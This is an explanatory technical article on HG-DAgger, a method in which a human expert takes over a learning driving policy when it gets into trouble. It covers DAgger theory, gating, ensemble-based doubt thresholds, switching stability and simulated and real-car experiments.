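# HG-DAgger and the design of human-gated interactive imitation learning

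## How a robot drifts from its demonstrations, and how DAgger responds

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) is a method for teaching a robot by example. A person watches the robot work, takes full control when it gets into trouble, brings it back to a safe situation and then hands back control. The robot learns from what the person did while in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. Other groups have since applied the design to robot arms and to large pretrained robot policies.

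The method is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns from an expert's behavior instead of from a reward or hand-written rules. A policy is the rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. For a car, the observation might be a camera image or a list of distances to the lane edges, and the action a steering angle and a speed. The policy being trained is called the novice. The expert is the person who demonstrates the task and supervises the novice, though in some simulations a program fills this role. The state is the full situation of the robot and its surroundings, while the observation is the part of the state that reaches the novice. This distinction matters with human experts because a driver sees and feels much that the novice's sensors don't detect.

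### Behavioral cloning and covariate shift

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. The expert performs the task, a computer records each state $s$ together with the expert's action $a$, and a learning algorithm fits a policy $\pi_\theta$ to the recording. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, write the objective as

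$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2$$

Training finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average squared distance between the novice's action and the expert's action over the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$. For a novice that only steers, the squared distance is the squared difference between two steering commands.

The problem is that the average covers only states the expert visited. For example, a car might learn from a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The novice copies this driver almost perfectly, but a slightly wrong command puts the car a little to the right of anywhere the driver ever was. The view from there differs from every view in the training data, so the next command is likely to be a little worse, and the car drifts toward the edge of the road. The data contain no examples of steering back, because the driver never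 had to do it. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy itself reaches is called covariate shift, and the resulting buildup of errors is called compounding error.

Engineers ran into this problem as soon as they used neural networks to drive. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described it in ALVINN, a small network that learned to drive a converted van by watching a person steer. Since the person drove down the center of the road, the training data would contain no examples of recovering from being off-center. To add such examples, he used software to make 14 more images from each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, each with a steering direction altered to bring the van back on course. A quarter of a century later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at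 the chip company NVIDIA used a similar method in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They warned that a car trained only on human driving data would slowly drift off the road, so they added views from two side cameras and artificial rotations, with labels that steered the car back within two seconds.

That works because lane keeping is geometrically simple, so one can compute both how the road would look from a meter to the left and which way to steer from there. The NVIDIA method still assumed flat ground and distorted anything that rose above it, such as other cars, poles and trees. There is no equally simple formula for the recovery action of a gripper fitting a part into a slot, so someone has to demonstrate it.

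The problem has persisted through several generations of networks. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that cloning human driving logs is still the dominant way to train models that plan a path directly from sensor data. When they started a cloned policy near the road boundary in simulation, it steered too little and left the road.

### The DAgger loop

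DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses the cause of the mismatch. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed letting the novice make mistakes and then asking the expert what the novice should have done in the states it reached.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learning algorithm trains a first novice on the recording, exactly as in behavioral cloning.
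2. The novice attempts the task (a "rollout") and reaches whatever states its own errors lead to.
3. For every state in that rollout, the expert supplies a label: the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new pairs of state and label join all the earlier data.
5. The algorithm trains a new novice on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the designer keeps whichever novice does best on a validation test. In the car example, the first novice wanders toward the verge, the expert labels those moments "steer left", and the second novice trains with those labels, which the first one lacked. The second novice will make different mistakes, and the next round collects labels for those.

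Step 2 has an optional refinement. During a rollout the expert may do some of the driving, in a proportion that Ross and colleagues call $\beta$. In round $i$ the robot follows the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\hat{\pi}_i$ the current novice. As Kelly and colleagues put it, this amounts to a weighted coin toss at every time step: with probability $\beta$ the robot executes the expert's action, otherwise the novice's. The expert labels the state either way. At $\beta = 1$ the novice never acts, the data cover only the expert's own states, and DAgger reduces to behavioral cloning. At $\beta = 0$ the expert labels everything and drives nothing. Ross and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 1 in the first round, when there is no novice yet, and afterwards either drop it straight to 0 or let it shrink from round to round.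 Their theory requires only that its average over the rounds tend to zero.

The DAgger paper tested the loop on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A human expert gave the correct joystick position for each game image, and a simple linear controller had to learn to steer from these labels. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's good laps were all similar and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, using about 1,000 new labels per round and $\beta$ set to zero after the first round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

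In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the paper used a planning program as the expert and compared ways of reducing $\beta$. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when $\beta$ was halved each round and 2,980 when it dropped straight to zero; a full stage measures about 4,200 to 4,300. The paper suggests that the early novices got stuck against obstacles and filled the data with near-identical images, and that an occasional action from the expert freed them. Reducing $\beta$ much more slowly, by a tenth each round, delayed learning. The better settings differed only modestly, but a person's answers, unlike the planner's, might depend on whether their last command took effect.

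### What the guarantee covers

Over a task of $T$ steps, a cloned policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can, in the worst case, exceed the expert's task cost by $T^2\epsilon$. Given enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is measured on the states the novices visit, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the label for every state the novice reaches is the action the expert's own policy would choose there.

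The two bounds can differ greatly. A one-minute drive at five commands a second has 300 steps, each with a cost of at most 1. With one error in a thousand steps, the quadratic bound on the extra cost is 90, while the linear bound is 0.3 times $u$, plus a constant. The value of $u$ stays small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake. If a single bad action can't be corrected, as when a car goes off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps in the task, and the linear bound loses its advantage.

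The assumption about labels matters most when the expert is human. The bound compares the novice with whatever policy produced the labels. If a person labels from the passenger seat differently from how they would drive, DAgger trains the novice to match the labels rather than the person's driving.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that only some forms of cloning have quadratic growth in error. Cloning's error also grows only linearly if the expert is deterministic, a single policy serves all time steps, and the algorithm minimizes the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the novice more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Under these conditions, interactive methods cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions about the policies under consideration. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,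 longer tasks did not make the cloned policies worse. The main analysis assumes that the set of policies the algorithm can choose from includes the expert's, which is doubtful for a human who reacts to things the novice cannot observe.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that the favorable results depend on matching the expert's choice exactly, which is feasible for moves in a board game but not for a steering angle that can take any value. They constructed control problems in which small disturbances die out on their own and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even there, any smooth, deterministic novice that learns only from recordings makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses recordings that fit two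 different systems, each with its own expert, so the novice cannot tell which system it is in, and copying the expert well enough means destabilizing one of them.

Policies that commit to several actions at once ("action chunking") can escape this construction, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states also help. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no algorithm that learns from recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth. These are worst cases, and errors need not compound this badly in continuous control, as the walking robot of Foster and colleagues shows. Still, for physical robots, this result seems to make a stronger case for interaction with the expert than the original quadratic bound did.

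The practical evidence also favors DAgger, at least when the expert is a program. Rowe and colleagues trained the same driving network by cloning and by DAgger, and on a benchmark of reconstructed real streets the driving score was 18.6 for cloning and 30.1 for DAgger. Their expert was a policy with direct access to the positions of all vehicles, and it could label millions of states, which a person cannot do. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second manipulation task with 20 commands a second would need 600 labels for each attempt, and a person would have to estimate the right motion for each one after the moment had passed.

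### The gate

If people are to serve as experts, then, it may be better to let them drive some of the time and to record what they do. That raises the question of who is in control when. Kelly and colleagues use the term gating function, or gate, for the rule that decides at each moment whether the robot executes the expert's action or the novice's. If $g = 1$ stands for the expert and $g = 0$ for the novice, the executed action is

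$$a = g\,a_{\text{expert}} + (1-g)\,a_{\text{novice}}$$

DAgger already has a gate, a coin toss that lets the expert's command through with probability $\beta$. This is an odd gate for a human expert because it does not depend on what is happening on the road. At $\beta = 0.5$ and five commands a second, the expert has a 1 in 32 chance of keeping control for one full second. Kelly and colleagues argue that people give worse labels when they cannot feel the effect of their own actions, and HG-DAgger starts from this argument.

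A more sensible gate responds to the situation, and either the person or the robot can operate it. In human-gated learning, such as HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take control. In robot-gated learning, the system decides when to ask for help, usually based on an estimate of its uncertainty or risk. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) use these two terms in *ThriftyDAgger*. They favor robot gating because, they argue, a human gate requires someone to watch the robot continuously and does not scale to a few people supervising many robots.

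The two gates also use different information. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) defines the human's criterion for stepping in as a function $I^{\text{exp}}(s, a_r, a_h)$ of the state, the robot's action and the human's preferred action. The robot's criterion for requesting help, $I^r(s, a_r)$, omits the last term because the robot doesn't know what the person would do until they take over. A person can therefore step in when they disagree with the robot's action, for example because they would already be braking, whereas the robot has to predict the disagreement. But the person must notice the disagreement in time to act on it.

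## The HG-DAgger procedure and its safety argument

Kelly and colleagues raise two objections to using DAgger with a human expert. It can lower the quality of the expert's labels, and it raises a safety concern because a barely trained novice does some or all of the driving during data collection. HG-DAgger addresses both by giving the expert sole control from takeover to hand-back.

### The case against labeling without control

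Drivers steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. At $\beta = 0$ the car doesn't respond to them, so they have to guess how much steering would have been enough. With a higher $\beta$, it responds some of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that drivers perceive this as actuator lag, a delay between a command and its effect, and change how they drive to compensate. A driver might turn the wheel further than usual, for example, and the novice would then learn to oversteer.

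The expert gets little continuous control in the version of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues used for comparison. They set $\beta$, the probability that the expert controls a given step, to 0.85 in the first round and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. If each step's choice of controller is independent, the expert keeps control for ten steps in a row with probability $\beta^{10}$, and an average stretch of expert control lasts $1/(1-\beta)$ steps.

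| Round | $\beta$ | Chance that the expert controls ten given steps in a row | Average stretch of expert control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 19.7% | 6.7 steps |
| 2 | 0.72 | 3.9% | 3.6 steps |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.76% | 2.6 steps |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.15% | 2.1 steps |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.03% | 1.8 steps |

In the fifth round, the car still executes the expert's command 44% of the time. But at ten commands a second, the average stretch of expert control lasts less than a fifth of a second, which is hardly long enough for the expert to see the effect of turning the wheel.

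Reducing $\beta$ more slowly would give the expert longer stretches of control and limit the harm an early novice can do. It would also make the data more like behavioral cloning data, which contain few recoveries. Kelly and colleagues doubt that there is always a value of $\beta$ that balances these effects well enough. Searching for one on a real car is also risky, because each value tried determines how much an untrained novice drives.

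### How well the evidence supports the case

The main evidence on labels comes from *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), in which ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In "human-centric" sampling, each student steered the arm through 60 demonstrations with a game controller. In "robot-centric" sampling, each student gave 20 such demonstrations and then labeled 40 attempts by the novice, watching each on video at half speed and using a mouse to show what the arm should have done. Novices trained on the human-centric data succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with 40% for those trained on the robot-centric data.

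Five of the students then demonstrated the task again and tried to reproduce their own commands in the labeling interface. The correlation between their original commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it (1 is a perfect match). So the labels differed considerably from what the same people did when in control. The mouse and the slowed video may explain some of the difference, because the experiment changed these along with the feedback.

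This supports the objection to $\beta = 0$, but it doesn't test actuator lag. Laskey and colleagues left out DAgger's random choice between expert and novice control because an expert reviewing a recording can't share control. Kelly and colleagues cite work on assisted wheelchairs and remote manipulators as evidence that people are sensitive to delay. They also hypothesize that lag explains DAgger's unstable results in the later rounds of their own driving tests.

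Laskey and colleagues offer a second explanation for the poor results of labeling, and it also applies to HG-DAgger. The novice's mistakes lead to states where the right action is harder to learn. Pushing an object clear mostly takes forward and sideways movements, but after a mistake the arm may have to back up or turn sharply. In a simulation, they trained a linear policy to steer a moving point to a target. The point had a mass of 1 in one region and 4 in another, so each region called for a different rule. The demonstrations stayed in the first region, and a policy trained on them matched the expert. DAgger's rollouts strayed into the second region, and a single linear policy couldn't fit both rules.

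They also proved that DAgger can settle on a bad policy permanently. In their example, the novice can only go left everywhere or right everywhere, and left is better. If chance events in the first demonstrations make "right" look better, the novice goes right, and most of the labels it then receives are also "right". This happens with probability 1/4 after one initial demonstration and 1/256 after four. A novice that could choose a different action in each state would recover.

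In a simulated grid world with a program as the expert, DAgger beat cloning when the novice was a linear classifier. With deep decision trees, the two did about equally well, even when each label had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. Laskey and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary demonstrations may be preferable when the expert is human and the novice is flexible. HG-DAgger is a compromise between the two kinds of sampling, because the expert has full control, as in a demonstration, but each correction starts in a state that the novice's mistakes led to.

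### Switching and overcorrection

Kelly and colleagues also warn that switching between two stable controllers can destabilize the whole system. This is a well-established result in control theory. As *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes, it can happen in systems with just two variables. Let $x$ and $y$ be two deviations from the desired state, such as a car's position and heading errors in suitable units, and take these two controllers:

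$$\text{Controller 1:}\quad \dot{x} = -0.1x + y, \qquad \dot{y} = -4x - 0.1y$$

$$\text{Controller 2:}\quad \dot{x} = -0.1x + 4y, \qquad \dot{y} = -x - 0.1y$$

Under either controller alone, the deviation spirals toward zero along a shrinking ellipse, losing 27% of its size with every full turn. The ellipse is tall under controller 1 and wide under controller 2. A quarter turn under controller 1 takes the deviation from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0, -1.85)$, and a quarter turn under controller 2 then takes it to $(-3.42, 0)$. If the controllers keep switching every quarter turn, the deviation grows almost twelvefold with every full turn.

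This happens only if each switch comes at the right point in the turn, and a coin toss at every step doesn't time the switches that way. If the steps are short compared with a turn, the two controllers roughly average out, and any weighted average of these two is stable. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* gives an example in which the current state determines which controller is active, which is more like a person taking over when the car looks unsafe than like a coin toss.

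Control theorists have found conditions that make switching safe. One common approach, described in Peet's lecture notes, is to require a minimum time between switches. HG-DAgger's long stretches of control help space switches out, although the algorithm sets no minimum. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, mentions a human operator as one possible source of switching and gives a condition based on how far the system has strayed. Each controller needs its own measure of deviation, which must not rise while that controller is active. The system is stable if, whenever a controller resumes, its measure is lower than when it last gave up control.

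An expert who waits for the car to settle before handing back control may well meet this condition on the novice's side, provided that the novice is stable. The condition is harder to meet on the expert's side, because the car is usually in a worse state when the expert takes over than it was when the expert last handed back control. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so HG-DAgger may still be stable even if the condition fails. But the theory doesn't establish that HG-DAgger's switches are safer than DAgger's.

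The argument about overcorrection comes from aviation. In a pilot-induced oscillation, a pilot's attempts to steady an aircraft make it swing more. McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, lists excessive lag among the key causes, along with transitions in how the pilot behaves or how the aircraft responds. A coin toss that connects and disconnects the steering wheel many times a second would produce such transitions constantly. But the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes these oscillations as rare. Both works are about flight, so they make it plausible that a driver would overcorrect while labeling for DAgger, but they don't show how often this happens or how much it affects the novice.

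### The algorithm

HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's cycle of collecting data and retraining, and changes who operates the gate and what the system records.

1. The expert demonstrates the task. The recordings, $\mathcal{D}_{BC}$, form the initial dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and behavioral cloning on them produces the first novice.
2. The novice drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the car has become unsafe, they take over. At this moment the system writes the novice's doubt, a measure of its uncertainty, into a log $\mathcal{I}$.
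4. The expert drives the car back to a safe and stable state. At every step the system records the novice's observation together with the expert's action.
5. The expert hands back control and the novice drives on. Steps 3 to 5 repeat as often as the expert thinks necessary.
6. After a set number of rollouts, the algorithm trains a new novice on $\mathcal{D}$, which now includes all the corrections, and the next round begins at step 2.
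7. After the last round, the algorithm returns the final novice and a doubt threshold $\tau$ computed from the log.

Kelly and colleagues describe the gate using the permitted set $\mathcal{P}$, the states that the expert judges safe enough to leave to the novice:

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In round $i$, the car therefore follows the policy

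$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} \pi_H(x_t) & \text{outside the permitted set } (g = 1) \\ \pi_{N_i}(o_t) & \text{inside it } (g = 0) \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human expert and $\pi_{N_i}$ the current novice. The expert responds to the full state $x_t$, the novice only to its observation $o_t = \mathcal{O}(x_t)$. The new data from the round are

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, a_t) : x_t \in \xi_i \text{ and } g(x_t) = 1\}$$

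where $a_t$ is the expert's action and $\xi_i$ contains all the states from that round's rollouts. The condition $g(x_t) = 1$ restricts the data to corrections. Suppose that a rollout has 600 steps and the expert drives for 40 steps after one takeover and 20 after another. DAgger would add 600 labels to the dataset, but HG-DAgger adds 60 and discards 540 robot samples, a choice that later work on insertion tasks reconsidered.

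The data equation also pairs the expert's action with what the novice observes. If the expert swerves around a pothole that the sensors don't detect, the recording contains a swerve with no visible cause. More data of this kind won't help the novice learn when to swerve.

The equation for the gate is a simplification. Nobody writes down the permitted set $\mathcal{P}$, which exists only in the expert's judgment and may change as they come to trust or distrust the current novice. The equation also returns control to the novice the instant the car re-enters $\mathcal{P}$, but in the actual procedure the expert keeps control until the car has settled. The novice can therefore be driving when the car passes a position near the edge of the lane on the way out, and the expert when it passes the same position on the way back. The gate depends on the current state, the recent past, and how quickly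 the expert reacts.

DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over to HG-DAgger. The guarantee requires labels for the states the novice visits, but HG-DAgger collects none while the novice drives. Kelly and colleagues offer no bound to replace it. They expect the corrections to teach the novice to return to the paths in the expert's initial demonstrations.

### Doubt and the learned threshold

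To measure doubt, HG-DAgger trains several neural networks on the same data instead of one. Where the data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree on an action. Where the data are sparse, each network fills the gap in its own way and their answers diverge. Doubt summarizes this disagreement:

$$d_N(o_t) = \|\mathrm{diag}(C_t)\|_2$$

Here $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs for observation $o_t$. Its main diagonal contains the variances of the two outputs, steering angle and speed. Doubt is the square root of the sum of the squared variances. It does not include the off-diagonal entries, which describe how the two outputs vary together.

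For example, suppose four networks output steering angles of 2, 4, 4 and 6 degrees, and speeds of 4, 4.5, 4.5 and 5 meters per second. The variances are 2 for steering and 0.125 for speed, so doubt is $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.125^2} \approx 2.0$, almost all from steering. If the angles were in radians, the steering variance would be only 0.0006 and doubt would be 0.125, almost all from speed. The two outputs need comparable scales for doubt to reflect both.

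Kelly and colleagues expect high doubt to signal danger for two reasons. The novice has little training data in such states, and experts tend to avoid risky states, so the gaps in the data are likely to be dangerous places. To decide how much doubt is too much, they use the log of takeovers. If it has $N$ entries, with $N$ divisible by four, the threshold is the mean of the last quarter:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N/4}\sum_{k=3N/4+1}^{N} \mathcal{I}[k]$$

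They leave out the earlier entries because those come from less experienced novices, which resemble the final one less. Suppose that the doubt at eight takeovers was, in order, 0.42, 0.31, 0.38, 0.27, 0.33, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. The last quarter consists of 0.20 and 0.16, so $\tau = 0.18$. The mean of all eight would be 0.29. (The formula as printed in the HG-DAgger paper, with entries numbered from 1, would add the last three values and divide by two, giving 0.30. The paper's own description in words, the mean of the final 25%, is clearly what it intends.)

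The threshold yields an estimate of the permitted set:

$$\hat{\mathcal{P}} = \{x_t \mid d_N(\mathcal{O}(x_t)) \le \tau\}$$

This estimate can classify a state as safe even when the expert's takeover there was used to compute it. In the example, the expert took over at a doubt of 0.16, so they considered that state unsafe, yet it lies below 0.18 and inside $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$. This happens because the estimate is a mean, and unless all the values in the last quarter are equal, at least one falls below it.

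The threshold also depends on the expert's timing. If the expert had reacted more slowly at the last two takeovers, the car would probably have strayed further from familiar states, and the logged doubts might have been 0.30 and 0.26. Then $\tau$ would be 0.28, and every state with a doubt between 0.18 and 0.28 would count as permitted. Even with the same novice, the later an expert takes over, the more lenient the threshold tends to be. But if all the networks agree on a wrong action, doubt is low whenever the expert takes over, and the takeover lowers $\tau$ even though low doubt did not indicate safety there.

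### EnsembleDAgger: doubt as a gate

In HG-DAgger, doubt has no influence on who drives. In the method it comes from, EnsembleDAgger, it does. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the novice act only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\|\bar{a}_{\text{nov}} - a_{\text{exp}}\|^2 \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{nov}} \le \chi$$

EnsembleDAgger uses two thresholds. One limits the discrepancy between the networks' average action and the expert's action, and the other limits doubt, measured by the variance of the networks' actions. The symbol $\tau$ is the discrepancy threshold in EnsembleDAgger but the doubt threshold in HG-DAgger.

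An earlier method, SafeDAgger, relied on discrepancy alone. Menda and colleagues object that a single limit is too strict on open ground and too loose next to a wall, where even a small deviation from the expert's action can cause a crash. The novice may also agree with the expert by chance in a state it has not been trained on. They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum, with each rule set to give the novice control in the same share of all possible states. These states clustered around the training data under the doubt rule but were scattered under the discrepancy rule, some of them in dangerous regions where the two policies happened to coincide.

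A second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six control outputs. When both rules reduced the joint performance of novice and expert during training by the same amount, the doubt rule produced better novices than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules together was more cautious than using either alone, but it produced a slightly better novice than the doubt rule at only one of the five settings.

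Menda and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar states and unsafe states are not the same. Some tasks have bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to danger. Data are plentiful there, so doubt is low, but a small error still causes a failure. HG-DAgger's test task, weaving between stationary cars, seems to have such bottlenecks. Menda and colleagues also assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state. If the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the networks may all learn to steer straight at it, and doubt will be low.

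They set both limits by hand and had no method for choosing them. HG-DAgger addresses this by learning its threshold. Their experts were programs, which can easily provide an action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later extension, notes that having the expert's action always available avoids the delay while a person decides whether to step in. But a human expert would have to keep steering without knowing whether the wheel was controlling the car, and HG-DAgger was designed to avoid this problem.

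### What safety depends on

HG-DAgger addresses the safety objection by letting the expert stop the novice, but it also gives an early novice longer stretches of control than DAgger does under the $\beta$ schedule above. With that schedule, the chance that the novice controls ten given steps in a row is practically zero in the first round and about 0.3% in the fifth. HG-DAgger lets even the first novice drive continuously until the expert steps in.

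Whether training becomes safer therefore depends on the expert, who has to watch constantly, recognize danger while there is still room to recover, and then drive well from an awkward position. Kelly and colleagues state that the expert is responsible for safety during training, and they exclude domains where people can't react quickly enough. The threshold $\tau$ provides no backup during training because the algorithm computes it only after the last round. Kelly and colleagues propose using it afterward to decide when the trained novice should hand over to a more conservative controller.

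The robot can also ask for help while the expert watches, as in Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), which came nine years before HG-DAgger. Their robot pauses and requests an action when the current state is too far from all earlier demonstrations or when it isn't confident enough in its choice. If it acts on its own and makes a mistake, the teacher can tell it afterwards what it should have done.

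The test used a driving simulator, where a car moving at 60 miles an hour had to change lanes to pass slower traffic. Each demonstration was a single choice to stay in lane, move left or move right. With only the robot's requests for demonstrations, it needed 504 demonstrations, and in the final test it was in contact with another car 1.9% of the time. With only the teacher's corrections, it needed 547 and had no collisions in the final test. With both requests and corrections, it needed 703 and also had no collisions.

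The methods differed more during training. Corrections alone led to 278 collisions, compared with 188 for the combination, because requests by the robot prevented many accidents that the teacher could only correct after the fact. This suggests that a purely human gate is less safe, but the comparison with HG-DAgger is loose, since an expert who can take over may prevent a collision. The result also comes from a single teacher, one of the two researchers, for whom the simulation ran at less than half speed in the corrections-only condition.

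Kelly and colleagues call Confidence-Based Autonomy the closest method to their own and object that its requests can lead to the same kind of switching as in DAgger. The objection has some force for driving, because Chernova and Veloso assume that the robot can pause while it waits for an answer, and a car at speed can't. Kelly and colleagues are only partly right to contrast their learned threshold with one set ad hoc. Confidence-Based Autonomy does set its distance limit that way, at three times the average distance between neighboring data points, but it sets its confidence limits from data. It tests the policy on held-out demonstrations and averages the policy's confidence over the ones the policy gets wrong. HG-DAgger's $\tau$ is a similar average, based on the expert's takeovers instead of the policy's errors on held-out data.

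The two methods also record different things when the expert corrects a mistake. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, the teacher's correction applies to the earlier state in which the robot chose wrongly. If the car has come too close to the one in front, the teacher can indicate that it should already have changed lanes. HG-DAgger starts recording at the takeover, when the car is already too close. The novice learns how to get out of that position, but the correction contains no example of the earlier lane change.

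## The HG-DAgger driving experiments

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars in the way. The novice had to weave between the cars without leaving the road. The experiments compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioral cloning in simulation and on a real car.

### The task and the label budget

The obstacles stood about 30 meters apart, with up to 5 meters of random variation, each in a randomly chosen lane, left or right. All vehicles measured 4 by 1.5 meters, and each lane was 3 meters wide. An obstacle in the middle of its lane therefore left a gap of 3.75 meters, two and a half times the width of the novice's car.

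The novice received seven numbers: the car's distance from the line between the lanes, its heading, its speed, its distances to the two edges of its lane, and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It output a steering angle and a speed. This is a much smaller learning problem than driving from camera images, and even the seven numbers overlap. If all lanes are 3 meters wide, a car 1 meter to the right of the center line must be 1 meter from one edge of its lane and 2 meters from the other.

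The main measures were collisions and road departures per meter. A departure counted only when the car's center of mass left the road, so the car could be almost halfway over the edge without counting as a departure.

An expert first drove normally to provide 10,000 labels, and behavioral cloning on these labels produced the starting novice for all three methods. Kelly and colleagues avoided starting from an untrained network because it would reach many states that a competent driver never sees, where labels would be of little use. Each method then added 2,000 labels in each of five more rounds, for a total of 20,000. The exception was HG-DAgger, which used fewer in its last round because the novice by then avoided trouble well enough that the expert had little to correct.

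This budget gives the methods the same number of labels but not the same supervision time. In DAgger, 2,000 labels take 2,000 steps of driving. In HG-DAgger, if the expert is in control for a fifth of the time, 2,000 labels take 10,000 steps, and the expert must watch them all. As the novice improves, the next 2,000 labels take longer to collect. Kelly and colleagues call HG-DAgger more sample-efficient because it learns more per label, but this doesn't establish that it learns more per hour of an expert's attention.

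### The test vehicle

The real car was an MG-GS made by the Chinese carmaker SAIC, and a SAIC subsidiary helped fund the work. The car had a laser scanner and precise positioning. It drove through an open test area, while the two-lane road and the obstacle cars the novice responded to existed only in software.

A safety driver monitored the car at all times, and the expert, who could see the simulated road and obstacles, had a separate steering wheel and pedals. In HG-DAgger, the expert took over by turning this wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. Taking over required no extra action, because a driver who sees danger will turn the wheel anyway. Requiring a button press to hand back control makes it unlikely that the expert would do so by accident.

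The set-up was safer than the algorithm alone would be, because the safety driver could act if the expert failed to. Hitting a virtual car also does no damage, and an expert who knows this might wait longer before taking over than on a road with real obstacles. Later takeovers would change both the corrections and the doubt threshold $\tau$.

### Learning curves in simulation

The simulation used a bicycle model with the test vehicle's dimensions. This standard simplification treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as one. Kelly and colleagues tested every novice on the same eight randomly chosen obstacle layouts and starting positions. They plotted collision and departure rates against the number of labels, on scales that run to about 6 events per kilometer, or roughly one event for every five or six obstacles.

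HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods by both measures. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues tentatively attribute to actuator lag.

None of their experiments tests this hypothesis. The timing is consistent with it, because $\beta$ was lowest in those rounds, but a low $\beta$ also gives the novice more control, which leads to more of the awkward states that Laskey and colleagues found hard to learn from. The instability could also be variation between training runs, since two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can drive quite differently. Kelly and colleagues don't report repeating the training. Their error bars show a standard deviation, apparently over the eight layouts, which measures how much a novice's performance varies from road to road, not how much it would change with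 retraining. They also don't say whether the DAgger and cloning novices were ensembles like HG-DAgger's. If they were single networks, some of HG-DAgger's steadiness could come from averaging.

In a 2022 class presentation on the paper, Adeet Parikh interpreted the curves as showing that behavioral cloning also got worse with more data. If he is right, lag can't fully explain the decline, because the expert has full control throughout in behavioral cloning.

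The closest test of the idea with a larger group of people is in *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022). In a driving simulator, 42 people each taught a car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles, once by cloning, once by DAgger, and once by a version of DAgger that corrected their labels. In both DAgger conditions, the novice drove while the person turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. To let the system learn their habits, each person first labeled prerecorded drives for which a planning program had computed the ideal steering. The system then used the differences between their labels and the ideal steering to adjust their later labels.

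Novices trained on the corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained by ordinary DAgger. The advantage tended to be larger for people who gave their labels later than the ideal (a correlation of 0.36). Late labels therefore seem to harm DAgger, although the correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation between people. The study doesn't test Kelly and colleagues' explanation directly, because control never switched between person and novice. It also shows that labels given without control can be useful, since ordinary DAgger ended its drives closer to the ball than cloning did, with an average remaining distance of 24.8 against 28.2.

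### Results on the real car

For the test vehicle, Kelly and colleagues used the same five random obstacle layouts for each method and counted events over the first 5,000 recorded samples. They did not state the distances driven, but dividing the number of events by the rate per meter gives them.

| | Cloning | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Road departures | 6 | 1 | 0 |
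| Collisions per km | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Departures per km | 5.84 | 1.02 | 0 |
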